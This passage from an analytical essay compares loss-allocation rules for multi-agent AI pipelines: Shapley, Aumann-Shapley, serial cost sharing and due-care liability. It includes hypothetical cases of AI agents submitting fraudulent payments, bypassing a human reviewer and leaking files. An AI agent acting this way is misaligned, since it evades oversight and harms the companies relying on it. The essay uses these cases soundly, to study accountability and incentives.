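For the reviewer, the marginal harm of another hour is 2xy. At fraction t, the amounts are 10t hours and 3t errors per hour, so the marginal harm is 60t². The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average marginal harm is $20 and the reviewer's share is 10 × $20 = $200. For the agent, the marginal harm of another error per hour is x², or 100t². Its average is $100/3, so the agent's share is 3 × $100/3 = $100.

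| Rule | Reviewer (hours) | Agent (error rate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Shapley value | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Last-in | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The reviewer's share is twice the agent's because the harm grows with the square of the hours. Cutting the hours by 10% would have saved $57, while cutting the error rate by 10% would have saved $30. A company that uses the Aumann-Shapley shares to decide where to look first will start with the gap in review, whereas the Shapley value would give it no reason to start with one rather than the other.

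This comparison is between equal percentage cuts, and the company still has to consider what each cut would cost. One hour less would have saved $57, but one error per hour less would have saved $100. (Whether the rule leads the parties themselves to take enough care is a separate question.)

### The Shapley value in small steps

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) relates the two rules by dividing each amount into equal pieces, treating every piece as a separate party, computing the Shapley value, and adding up the charges for each real party's pieces.

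| Pieces per amount | Reviewer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 125 |
| 10 | 195 | 105 |
| 100 | 199.5 | 100.5 |

If the hours and the errors are each a single piece, a random order adds all of one before any of the other. With a hundred pieces each, almost every random order adds hours and errors at about the same pace, so the average approaches the Aumann-Shapley shares. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that nobody gains by splitting or merging their amounts, because the rule treats units as the parties.

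### When the two rules agree

Dividing the amounts into pieces doesn't change the shares if the harm is a sum of products and no amount appears more than once in the same product (a multilinear function). Both rules then split each product equally among the amounts in it.

Expected harm has this form when components fail independently. If p(T), p(A) and p(H) are the probabilities that T, A and H fail in the payment case, the expected loss from a batch like that one, in thousands of dollars, is

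12p(A) + 18p(T)p(A) + 36p(A)p(H) + 54p(T)p(A)p(H)

The multilinear extension, a formula the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, multiplies each interaction term by the probability that all of its parties fail. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* cites Owen for the agreement between the two rules. Suppose T fails 10% of the time, A 5% and H 40%. The expected loss is $1,518 a batch, and both rules assign $81 of it to T, $1,041 to A and $396 to H. Firms could use these figures to price a contract before anything goes wrong. If all three probabilities are 1, the shares are again 27, 57 and 36.

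The Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley rule stop agreeing when one party's probability appears twice in a product. Suppose one supplier's model both prepares payments and checks them, failing at each job independently with probability p, and H fails independently with probability q. If a loss of 120 occurs only when all three failures do, the expected loss is 120p²q. The Shapley value splits it equally between the supplier and H's employer, while the Aumann-Shapley rule assigns two thirds to the supplier. If the model tends to make the same mistake in both jobs, its failures are not independent and the formula probably understates the expected loss.

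The two rules agree on terms that involve only one amount, whatever their shape. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove that only one method, which they call Aumann-Shapley-Shubik, satisfies their four axioms for any function that adds such terms to a multilinear one. The harm from Lando and Schweizer's polluting firms is an example. It is the square of total emissions, x² + 2xy + y², and both rules assign the firms 600 and 1,000 when the comparison is with no emissions.

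If the harm were the cube of the total, the two rules would divide it differently. For amounts of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that the Aumann-Shapley rule divides the harm of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Only the Aumann-Shapley rule assigns the same amount of harm to each unit. That seems fairer when the units are interchangeable, since nobody can tell one firm's smoke from the other's.

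### Telephone bills, trading desks and neural networks

A company with one product can recover its costs by charging every customer the average cost per unit. The Aumann-Shapley rule extends this to several products that share costs. *Cost sharing* reports that Billera, Heath and Raanan applied the rule to telephone billing in 1978 so that the charges would cover the cost of the service. In 1982 Billera and Heath, and separately Mirman and Tauman, justified these prices from economic axioms alone.

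In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices Under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) compared these prices with marginal cost prices, which charge every unit what the last one cost. In the bookkeeping example, marginal cost prices would charge the reviewer 10 × 60 = $600 and the agent 3 × 100 = $300, for a total of $900, three times the actual loss. Samet and Tauman showed that requiring the charges to cover the cost exactly leads to the Aumann-Shapley prices.

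The Aumann-Shapley rule also suits the allocation of risk capital, the money a bank holds against losses. Suppose two trading desks have independent results with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. Their combined standard deviation is $5 million, because one desk's gains sometimes offset the other's losses. The Aumann-Shapley rule divides the $5 million into $1.8 million and $3.2 million, while the Shapley value divides it into $2 million and $3 million. The Aumann-Shapley shares are easy to calculate because doubling every position doubles the risk. Each desk's marginal risk therefore stays the same as all positions grow in proportion from zero to their current size, and the bank can measure it at current positions.

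In machine learning, the rule is known as integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used it to divide a neural network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The calculation can start from a black image and brighten all the pixels together until they match the real one. It needs only a few calls to the software that computes gradients. The paper claimed that no other method met its axioms, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

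Gradients make the rule fast to compute. In *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, it took about 9 milliseconds for a million users of the social network Bluesky, while estimating Shapley values by sampling took about 15 minutes. Among all 1,671,587 users in the data, the top tenth by followers received 24% of the attribution for one topic, but in samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, their share was 48%. The Bluesky calculation was possible because its designers chose the formula that connects users to the outcome, whereas investigators of a pipeline must estimate that formula.

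### Aumann-SHAP

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) combines the small steps with interaction terms. It computes each interaction term as usual, then divides it according to how it grows as its members' amounts rise step by step. Belahcen and Mussard use the method to explain what would change a model's decision, such as which changes to a loan application would have turned a refusal into an approval.

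When Belahcen and Mussard divide x₁x₂², with both amounts rising from 0 to 1, the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3, compared with 1/2 each under an equal split. They describe the equal split as biased. But their test treats the Aumann-Shapley division as the correct answer, so it confirms that their calculation works without showing which division is fairer.

Their other tests use real data:

- Among 138 loan applicants with low scores, the method changed the ranking of the features in 17 cases, or 12.3%.
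- In a comparison of two heart patients, an equal split gave higher cholesterol a contribution of +0.0034 to the predicted risk of disease through one interaction term. Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044.
- To make an image classifier read a handwritten 1 as a 7, changing the 4 pixels that the method ranked highest was enough. An equal split needed 5, and ranking pixels by how much they differed needed 14.

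The image result is mostly evidence for the whole Shapley family over a crude ranking, since the small steps saved only one pixel. The cholesterol result is more striking because, according to Belahcen and Mussard, the equal split had the wrong sign. However, that result concerns one pair of patients and a model built from decision trees, whose output jumps at thresholds, and their proof that the shares converge covers only smooth models.

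Dividing the amounts into steps also requires many more replays when each combination must be replayed. Three amounts with ten steps each have 11³ = 1,331 combinations, compared with eight in a harm table. At 100 replays per combination, that is 133,100 replays.

### Risks that multiply

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) avoid the steps by taking logarithms. They model the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as a product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. They then ask how much of the increase due to AI comes from each factor.

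Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each one four times as likely to succeed, so the risk is eight times higher. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition: log 2 + log 4 = log 8. The attackers' share is log 2/log 8, or 1/3, and the share for the higher success rate is 2/3. Each factor adds the same logarithm whether it is counted first or second, so the order doesn't affect the shares. Applying the Shapley value to the risk itself would give 36% and 64%.

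No factor consistently ranked first across the nine attack scenarios, and attempts per attacker never did. Most of the estimates came from language models playing cybersecurity experts. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Logarithms work only if the harm is a product and the starting level is above zero. They can't divide the loss in the payment case, because the harm there is zero when everyone is careful, and log 0 is undefined.

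### Choosing the zero point, the path and the function

The Aumann-Shapley rule can start from zero, but zero is often an unreasonable standard. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) also warns that neither zero nor the average is always a good starting point. Suppose the bookkeeping contract allows a 2-hour gap in review and 1 error per hour. The harm at those levels is 2² × 1 = $4, which leaves $296 to divide.

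| Rule | Starting point | Reviewer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Zero | 200 | 100 |
| Shapley value | Zero | 150 | 150 |
| Aumann-Shapley | Tolerated amounts | 213 | 83 |
| Shapley value | Tolerated amounts | 192 | 104 |
| Logarithms | Tolerated amounts | 221 | 75 |

The straight path is a convention too. The agent made 3 errors an hour from the start, and only the hours increased. A path that followed this history would charge the reviewer the whole $300. Choosing the straight path therefore needs a reason other than realism, such as that it gives every unit the same price when harm depends only on the total.

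The rule also requires estimates of the harm at levels that never occurred, such as 5 hours and 1.5 errors per hour. An investigator could replay the pipeline at ten points along the path, then replay it at each point with each amount raised slightly in turn. For three amounts, that takes 40 sets of replays, far fewer than 1,331. But a slight increase changes the average loss only slightly, so random variation between replays can easily hide the change.

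Jumps in harm are a bigger problem for the Aumann-Shapley rule than kinks. Kinks usually cause few problems, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients give a network with kinks the same shares as smooth approximations to it. The token in the PocketOS case is an example of a jump, because it could either delete a storage volume or not. Treating its permissions as an amount would require putting them in some order, and almost all the harm would come from a single permission, so a harm table describes the case better.

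### When more of a fault costs less

Suppose an agent submits fraudulent payments of $1,000 each. The reviewer approves the first ten without reading them and stops the rest, so the number of payments that go out is the smaller of the number submitted and the number the reviewer will approve without reading.

If the agent submits 9 fraudulent payments, its amount is smaller than the reviewer's along the whole path. Another fraudulent payment always adds $1,000 to the loss, and another unread approval adds nothing, so the agent is responsible for the whole $9,000. If the agent submits 50, the loss is $10,000, but the reviewer's amount is now smaller along the whole path, so the reviewer is responsible for all of it. Submitting 41 more fraudulent payments therefore reduces the agent's share from $9,000 to zero. Under the Shapley value, its share would rise from $4,500 to $5,000.

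Smooth functions can have the same problem. If the harm is xy/(x + y) and y is 10, raising x from 10 to 40 increases the harm from 5 to 8 but lowers the first party's Aumann-Shapley share from 2.5 to 1.6.

Economists call the property that fails here demand monotonicity. It requires that raising your own amount never lowers your share. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) studies rules that are additive and charge nothing for an amount that never affects the total. It finds that no such rule has all three properties below.

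| Rule | Same shares whatever the units | Raising your amount never lowers your share | Same price per unit when only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aumann-Shapley | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serial cost sharing | No | Yes | No |

### Serial cost sharing

Serial cost sharing also protects small users from large ones. Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed it in *Serial Cost Sharing* for people who share one technology. Suppose three agents send 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 requests to the same tool, and the harm in dollars from slowing it down is the square of the total in thousands, 6² = 36.

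1. If every agent had sent 1, the total would have been 3 and the harm 9. Each agent pays a third of that, or $3.
2. If the two larger agents had then stopped at 2, the total would have been 5 and the harm 25. They split the extra 16, paying $8 more each.
3. The largest agent pays the remaining 36 − 25 = $11.

The serial charges are $3, $11 and $22. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges every agent the same price per request, so the charges are $6, $12 and $18. If the largest agent sends 10,000 requests instead of 3,000, the harm rises to $169. The smallest agent's Aumann-Shapley charge then rises from $6 to $13, although its own requests haven't changed, while its serial charge is still $3.

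This works when the parties contribute the same thing, such as requests to one tool, but it makes little sense to rank them from smallest to largest when their contributions are in different units, such as hours and error rates. Friedman and Moulin's version for such cases raises all the amounts at the same speed, each in its own units, and stops each one at its actual level. In the bookkeeping example, the reviewer pays $291 and the agent $9 if the review gap is measured in hours, but the reviewer pays $28 and the agent $272 if the same gap is measured in days.

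## Which rule leads each party to take care

The rules so far divide a loss after it happens, but they also affect future losses, because a party that expects to pay for its faults has a reason to prevent them. Precautions cost money, so preventing every loss is rarely worthwhile. Efficient care means taking the precautions that minimize the sum of precaution costs and expected harm.

A party chooses efficient care, given what the others do, if its charge changes one for one with the total harm. Suppose an extra check costs $300 and lowers the total expected harm by $414. The party will run the check if its charge falls by the full $414, but not if its charge falls by only $198.

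### How each charge responds to care

Last-in charges pass this test. A party's conduct changes the actual harm but not the harm used for comparison, so its charge rises and falls by the same amount as the loss.

Shapley charges usually give each party too little reason to take care. Because k parties split an interaction term equally, a party that removes the whole term by taking care lowers its own charge by only 1/k of that term.

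Suppose two parties fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the harm is D. If both failures are needed to cause the harm, the expected harm is p₁p₂D, and each party's Shapley charge is half of that. If either failure is enough, the expected harm is (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)D, and the first party's Shapley charge is (p₁ − p₁p₂/2)D. The table shows the effect per unit when the first party lowers p₁.

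| | Harm avoided | Fall in last-in charge | Fall in Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures needed | p₂D | p₂D | p₂D/2 |
| Either failure suffices | (1 − p₂)D | (1 − p₂)D | (1 − p₂/2)D |

If D is 100 and p₂ is one half, the harm avoided is 50 in both rows. The Shapley charge falls by 25 when both failures are needed and by 75 when either suffices. The Shapley value therefore gives too little reason for care in the first case and too much in the second.

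In the payment case, every interaction term is zero or positive, so the error is always on the side of too little care. Halving one party's failure rate from the level used earlier has these effects:

| Party | Failure rate | Loss avoided per batch | Fall in the party's Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% to 5% | $99 | $40.50 |
| A | 5% to 2.5% | $759 | $520.50 |
| H | 40% to 20% | $414 | $198 |

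A has the best incentive of the three because one of the four bad payments depends on A alone. H's employer would turn down any improvement that cost more than $198 a batch. Charging in pipeline order would give H the full incentive and T none, since T would be charged nothing whatever it did.

The Aumann-Shapley rule gives the same charges here, so it has the same weakness. In the bookkeeping example, where the harm was x²y, another hour without review adds $60 to the harm but only $40 to the reviewer's charge. Another error per hour adds $100 to the harm but only $33 to the agent's charge. Under the Shapley value, the reviewer's charge would rise by $30 and the agent's by $50, so the Aumann-Shapley rule gives the reviewer a stronger incentive to take care and the agent a weaker one.

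### Four cases

Often a party decides whether to take a precaution, rather than how much to spend on it. Suppose two parties each face that decision, the possible harm is 100, and a precaution costs either 30 or 60. The reference behaviour is to take the precaution, so a party that takes it pays nothing beyond its cost. A pair of decisions is an equilibrium if neither party could lower its own costs by changing only its own decision.

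| Case | Cheapest outcome overall | Who takes care under last-in charges | Who takes care under Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults needed, precaution costs 30 | One party takes care (total 30) | One party | One party |
| Both faults needed, precaution costs 60 | One party takes care (total 60) | One party | Neither |
| Either fault suffices, precaution costs 30 | Both take care (total 60) | Both or neither | Both |
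| Either fault suffices, precaution costs 60 | Neither takes care (total 100) | Both or neither | Both or neither |

Suppose a loss of 100 occurs only if both parties are careless, so a precaution by either one prevents all of it. Under the Shapley value, two careless parties pay 50 each, so a precaution costing 30 is worth buying and one costing 60 is not. At 60, both stay careless and the loss occurs, although either party could have prevented it for less than 100.

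The problem grows with the number of parties. *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) describes four bystanders, any of whom could prevent a $100 harm at a cost of $60. Each expects to pay a quarter of the damages, or $25, so none acts.

Last-in charges avoid this because each careless party owes the full 100. But if both are careless, the company collects 200 for a loss of 100. The parties also have to work out which of them will take care. If they can't communicate, there is another equilibrium in which each is careless 60% of the time, so both are careless 36% of the time. A careless party then expects to pay 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is what the precaution costs.

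When either fault alone is enough to cause the harm, two careless parties each have a last-in charge of zero. If the precaution costs each party 30, neither has a reason to take it while the other is careless. Both being careless is therefore an equilibrium, and the company loses 100 that the two could have prevented for 60. Both taking care is also an equilibrium, since a party that was careless alone would owe 100. Under the Shapley value, two careless parties would owe 50 each, and either would rather spend 30, so both taking care is the only equilibrium.

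If each party's precaution costs 60, preventing the loss costs 120, more than the loss of 100. Two parties who are already taking care may still continue under either rule, because the first to stop would save 60 but owe 100.

### When better performance brings more blame

The Shapley value can also discourage an improvement that costs nothing. When the payment agent in the earlier example bypassed its careless reviewer, the loss fell from 100 to 90, but the agent's share rose from 50 to 90.

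Triantafyllou and colleagues use a similar case to prove that no rule with full allocation, symmetry and the null-party condition can also have performance monotonicity, their term for the guarantee that better performance never brings more blame.

In the payment version, either party could at first have prevented the whole loss, so symmetry requires equal shares and full allocation makes them 50 each. Once the agent bypasses the reviewer, nothing the reviewer does affects the loss, so the reviewer's share must be zero and full allocation leaves the agent with all 90. Any formula that meets the three conditions gives the same result.

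In a gridworld simulation, one agent could take a penalty of 0.05 to overrule a second agent that might steer onto squares with a penalty of 0.5. Under last-in charges, the first agent received the least blame when it correctly estimated how the second would steer, which is also when it performed best. This was not the case under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents.

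Last-in charges looked much worse in a second simulation, where four agents with different weights moved through a graph. The team earned a reward at each step only if the agents taking the lower route had enough combined weight, but all four always took the upper route. The last-in charges added up to four times the loss when any single agent could have secured the reward by switching routes, and to zero when two had to switch.

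Average participation, the compromise rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, passed the gridworld test. In the graph, though, the total blame it assigned fell as more agents had to cooperate. Its formula would assign the whole loss when one agent was enough, a third when at least two were needed, and a fifteenth when all four were needed.

The rule's guarantee that better performance won't bring more blame also holds only if the same parties can still affect the loss. When the agent bypasses the reviewer, that condition fails, and the agent's blame under average participation rises from 50 to 60.

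Average participation does worse than the Shapley value across the four cases. When both faults are needed to cause the harm, two careless parties pay 50 each, so neither buys a precaution that costs 60. When either fault is enough, they pay only 16.7 each. The charge moves in the right direction but is too small to change their behaviour, so carelessness is an equilibrium even when the precaution costs 30.

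### Due care and the compensation principle

Lando and Schweizer seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the Shapley value leads every party to take efficient care under a due-care standard. They imagine two factories that pollute a river and kill fish worth 1 each.

| | B pollutes | B prevents pollution |
|---|---|---|
| A pollutes | 100 | 70 |
| A prevents pollution | 70 | 0 |

Prevention costs each factory 49. The total cost is lowest when both pay for prevention, at 98. If only one does, prevention and dead fish together cost 119, and if neither does, the dead fish cost 100.

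If both factories pollute, each one's last-in charge is 100 − 70 = 30. Each would rather pay 30 than spend 49 on prevention, so both polluting is an equilibrium. Both preventing is also an equilibrium, because a factory that polluted alone would owe 70, which is more than 49. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that due care by everyone is always an equilibrium under last-in charges. Lando and Schweizer add that when the last-in charges add up to less than the total harm, there can be a second, careless equilibrium.

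The Shapley value charges each polluting factory the average of 70 and 30, which is 50. That is just above 49, so both prevent.

The reason is more general than the Shapley value. If the two charges cover the full 100, at least one factory must owe 50 or more, however they divide the loss, and that factory will choose prevention. The other then faces a charge of 70 on its own and does the same. Lando and Schweizer call this the compensation principle. In symbols, let x* be the standard, x any other set of choices, cᵢ party i's precaution cost, dᵢ its charge and h the harm. If every party were content with x rather than meeting its standard, then for each of them

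cᵢ(x) + dᵢ(x) ≤ cᵢ(x*)

Adding these up, and using the fact that the charges cover at least h(x) − h(x*), gives

total precaution cost at x + h(x) ≤ total precaution cost at x* + h(x*)

But no combination costs less than x*, so x can be an equilibrium only if it costs the same. The proof requires that the standard is efficient, that a party that meets it pays nothing, and that the careless parties together pay for all the extra harm.

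*Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) proves a similar result for accidents that happen with some probability. If courts observe care perfectly and set the standard at the efficient level, due care by both parties is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. This holds whether careless parties split the damages equally or by degree of negligence, and even if the victim picks one of them to pay everything.

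### The four cases with an efficient standard

The due-care standard explains most of the apparent conflict between the two papers. In the four cases above, the reference behaviour required both parties to take the precaution, whether or not it was worth the cost. An efficient standard requires care only from the parties whose precautions are part of the outcome with the lowest total cost.

| Case | Who must take care | Who does under last-in charges | Who does under Shapley charges |
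|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults needed, precaution costs 30 | One named party | That party | That party |
| Both faults needed, precaution costs 60 | One named party | That party | That party |
| Either fault suffices, precaution costs 30 | Both | Both or neither | Both |
| Either fault suffices, precaution costs 60 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The second row shows the change most clearly. The standard now requires one party to take the precaution and excuses the other. If the named party is careless, it alone has departed from the standard and must bear the whole charge of 100, so it spends 60 on the precaution instead. Naming one of Dillbary's four bystanders as the one who must act would solve their problem in the same way.

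This also corrects H's incentive in the payment case. Suppose it is efficient for H to fail no more than 20% of the time, while T and A meet their standards at 10% and 5%. If H fails 40% of the time, H is the only party at fault, and its employer owes the whole $414 of extra expected loss. The Shapley value weakens incentives by dividing interaction terms among the parties, but when the others meet their standards, H's employer bears those terms in full.

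The remaining failure, in the third row under last-in charges, is a more extreme form of the fish example. Lando and Schweizer mention an Alabama case from 1928 in which a driver hit a pedestrian in a rented car with defective brakes. The driver had not tried to brake, and the court did not treat the rental company as a cause of the injury. If the driver could likewise use the defective brakes as an excuse, neither would have to pay. Lando and Schweizer want courts to hold both parties responsible whenever both were negligent.

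Last-in charges do lead both parties to take care in the third row if one of them is also the victim. Suppose a company runs one of the two leaking agents itself, so it bears whatever the other agent's supplier doesn't pay. If both parties were careless, the company would bear the full 100, so it would spend 30 on its own precaution. The supplier would then owe 100 if it were careless, so it would take care too.

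Triantafyllou and colleagues' impossibility result is still true under a standard of care, but it matters less. If the contract requires care from both the agent and the reviewer, the agent still owes 50 for relying on the careless reviewer and 90 for bypassing the review, but it owes nothing if it submits only correct payments. If submitting only correct payments costs 40, the agent does so, and it doesn't matter which of the other two charges is larger.

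If it costs the agent 60 to submit only correct payments and the reviewer at least 60 to read them properly, an efficient standard requires care only from the agent. The agent then owes 100 for the original conduct and 90 after the improvement, so it is charged less when it performs better. This gives up symmetry as Triantafyllou and colleagues define it, because only the agent pays even though either party could have prevented the loss. A contract can set out that choice in advance, but a rule that must work without information about anyone's duties can't, which is one reason the result matters more for scores used to train agents.

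Lando and Schweizer also assume that the parties choose at the same time, and further problems arise when parties act in turn. Even with simultaneous choices, we can't tell how often parties will end up in a bad equilibrium just from knowing that one exists. Under last-in charges, a factory that thought the other equally likely to pollute or not would expect to owe 50 for polluting, and would narrowly prefer to prevent. But both factories would be better off polluting together, at 30 each, so they have a reason to collude. In experiments with similar games that Lando and Schweizer cite, most people began with the inefficient choice and moved towards the efficient one only with repetition.

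The danger is smaller when accidents are rare and independent. If one careless agent leaks a file 1% of the time, the other agent's leaks will almost always happen when the first hasn't leaked, so the other agent's last-in charge will reflect nearly all the harm it causes. But designers can't assume independence, because two agents that run on the same model may leak at the same time for the same reason.

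### When the standard or the evidence is uncertain

The compensation principle makes exact shares less important for encouraging care. When courts can't separate the contributions, Lando and Schweizer suggest dividing the loss by a proxy, such as how much each firm emitted. Firms in a pipeline could likewise agree to divide the loss by fixed percentages among those that miss their standards, rather than pay for 800 replays. Exact shares still matter for fairness, but spending money to work out efficient standards and check compliance will probably prevent more losses.

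Setting the standard is the hard part because it requires knowing what each precaution costs and how much it saves when the other parties take theirs. If the contract requires every party to take every precaution, the result is the second of the four cases, in which both parties ignore a precaution that costs 60 because they expect to share the bill for the harm.

Golding also considers a court that measures care with random error, so that parties who take efficient care may still lose some cases. If the errors aren't too large, most sharing rules can still lead the parties to take efficient care, provided the court applies the right standard, which may differ from the efficient level of care. The right standard depends on the sharing rule, so firms can't choose the two separately. Golding also finds that dividing damages among the parties can work better than making one party pay everything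 when the parties know more than the court about their own circumstances. This would apply to a firm whose logs the other firms can't see.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that when it is unclear what the agents did, no party should get more blame than it would if the facts were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To achieve it, they compute a party's share of the blame for every pattern of behaviour that fits the evidence and assign the smallest.

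They compared this with two simpler methods. Using a single best estimate of how the agents behave typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assuming that the team performed as well as the evidence allowed kept the total blame within the true loss, but could still blame one agent too much. Taking each agent's smallest share avoided both errors but left more of the loss unassigned. With last-in charges, this method assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small.

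Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. In the fish example, if uncertainty lowers each factory's charge from 50 to 45, both will pay it rather than spend 49 on prevention. Protecting parties from excessive blame can therefore leave the victim worse off. Better logs would reduce the conflict between avoiding excessive blame and encouraging care, because they narrow the range of shares that fit the evidence.

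### Harm that remains after due care

Some harm remains even when everyone meets the standard. If T, A and H fail 10%, 5% and 20% of the time, the payment company still expects to lose $1,104 a batch. Economists call responsibility for this loss "residual liability".

Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, explain who bears the loss from an accident that happens even though everyone took due care. The victim normally bears it under a negligence rule, while the injurer bears it under strict liability, which doesn't require fault. The choice of rule mostly affects how much of an activity people engage in. A careful driver who covers 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as one who covers 1,000, but courts judge only how carefully each one drives.

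*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2005) describes a factory whose smoke does 150 of harm. Precautions costing 15 would reduce the harm by 30, and producing less would reduce it by another 20 but lose the factory 10 in profit. Both steps prevent more harm than they cost. A due-care standard that covers only the precautions leaves the harm at 120, because the factory owes nothing once it has taken them. Strict liability reduces the harm to 100, and the factory pays for what remains.

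A pipeline has the same gap. If A's developer earns a fee for every payment and owes nothing once A meets its standard, the developer has little reason to discourage the company from using A for riskier payments. The company bears the remaining losses, so it has a reason to avoid those uses, but it may know less than the developer about where A fails.

The two sides can share the residual loss. Carbonara and colleagues describe rules that divide it only when nobody was negligent. A careless party still pays for its carelessness under such a rule, so sharing need not weaken the incentive for care. They find that sharing can be better when both sides are about equally able to avoid the risk. In a pipeline, a simple way to share the loss would be to add a fixed charge to each payment and put it into a common fund.

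### Charging everyone for the full harm

A due-care standard is useless if nobody can observe what each party did. If the only evidence is the total harm, full allocation and efficient care conflict. Full allocation requires the parties' charges to add up to the total harm at every level of harm, so when the harm rises by $1, the charges together rise by $1. Efficient care requires each party's charge to rise by $1, which comes to $3 for three parties.

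Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that people who share what they produce together do too little, because each member bears the whole burden of extra effort but receives only part of the benefit. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, states the condition that must be dropped to fix this, which is that the members' shares always add up to the team's output. Holmstrom's remedy is a payment scheme without that condition, run by someone outside the team who can keep whatever the members aren't paid.

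Market prices can sometimes give a supplier a reason to invest in safety beyond its own liability. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) models an industrial operator that buys safer technology from a supplier. Both are strictly liable, and neither could pay for the whole damage alone. The operator takes too little care whatever its share of the damages. The supplier also invests too little if it faces competition. A monopoly supplier invests efficiently whatever its share, because it can raise its price by the full amount that the safer technology saves the operator. A tool supplier with few rivals may therefore need less liability than its contribution to past losses suggests.

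The direct remedy is to charge every party for the full marginal harm. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed this for pollution in 1988. Each polluter would pay a tax on the total pollution above a target and receive a subsidy if the total fell below it. Cooter and Porat keep the charge but remove the subsidy. In their example, two factories emit 150 each and three emit 100 each, for a total of 600, and the target is the efficient level of 500. Each factory owes 100, the entire excess, so it saves 1 by cutting its own pollution by 1. The factories respond by reducing the total to 500, and then nobody pays anything.

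The rule doesn't require anyone to divide the harm. Cooter and Porat recommend it where the total harm can be measured, the efficient total can be calculated and there are not too many injurers. A small pipeline could meet these conditions. The company knows what it lost each month, and it could base a target on the expected loss when everyone takes due care. One bad month may be bad luck, so the firms would have to compare losses with the target over a long enough period.

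The company would profit from a bad month because the rule collects more than the excess loss. If the target is 30 and the loss is 120, the firms behind T, A and H each owe the excess of 90, so the company collects 270. It could even arrange a bad month with the firm behind H by secretly refunding that firm's 90. The two would still collect 180 from the other firms, twice the excess loss.

Sending the 270 to an outsider removes that temptation, but the company then receives nothing for reporting the loss. The three firms could offer it 120 to keep quiet, which would more than cover its excess loss and save them 150. Only an independent record of losses would prevent this.

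Subsidies have a similar weakness. If Segerson's rule applied to the five factories, cutting pollution from 500 to 400 would earn each of them 100, or 500 in total, although the benefit of the cut is only 100. They would gain by agreeing to make the cut even if it cost them 300. Cooter and Porat avoid the problem by paying nothing for doing better than the target.

A party also needs more money to pay a charge that exceeds its share of the harm. As Jacob and Lovat explain, a firm with $1 million that could cause $10 million of damage treats the damage as if it were $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. In the four cases, a party with assets of 50 would ignore a precaution costing 60, even if its charge for carelessness were 100. Insurance could cover the charge, but the party would then lose its incentive to take care unless the insurer monitored its care or adjusted its premium.

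Large charges for other people's mistakes are also risky for the parties who owe them. Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) shows that Holmstrom's remedy works for people who care only about average outcomes but not, in general, for people who dislike risk. Among budget-balanced schemes, Rasmusen finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, achieves efficient effort in the widest range of circumstances. Few suppliers would sign a massacre contract, and most would demand a higher price for accepting a full charge for every other party's faults. The company would have to compare that price with the cost of observing each party's care directly.

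## Chains in which one fault triggers the next

In many pipelines, a later party goes wrong only because an earlier one already has. The faults in the payment case did not form such a chain. T, A and H acted one after another, but A would have skipped its check whatever details T returned.

Suppose three agents run an online shop. M monitors the servers, R repairs them and C deals with customers. M mistakes heavy traffic for an attack and takes the shop offline. R responds by restoring a backup without checking its date, which wipes out two days of orders. C then finds payments with no matching orders and refunds them, although the goods are already on their way. Amounts are again in thousands of dollars.

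| Agent | Fault | Immediate loss |
|---|---|---|
| M | Takes the shop offline for no reason | 12 |
| R | Restores an old backup | 30 |
| C | Refunds orders that have already gone out | 48 |

The total is 90. M's fault alone would have cost 12, and M's and R's together 42. The other two faults would have cost nothing without M's, because R would have had nothing to repair and C nothing to refund. C's fault would also have cost nothing if R had restored the right backup. The interaction terms are therefore 12 for M, 30 for M and R, and 48 for all three.

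### Orders that could not have happened

The Shapley value averages over six orderings of the agents, five of which could not have happened. In the ordering C, R, M, for example, C refunds the missing orders before any agent has deleted them. Using only the real ordering would assign each agent its own immediate loss. M's share would then be 12, although the company would have kept all 90 if M had read the traffic correctly.

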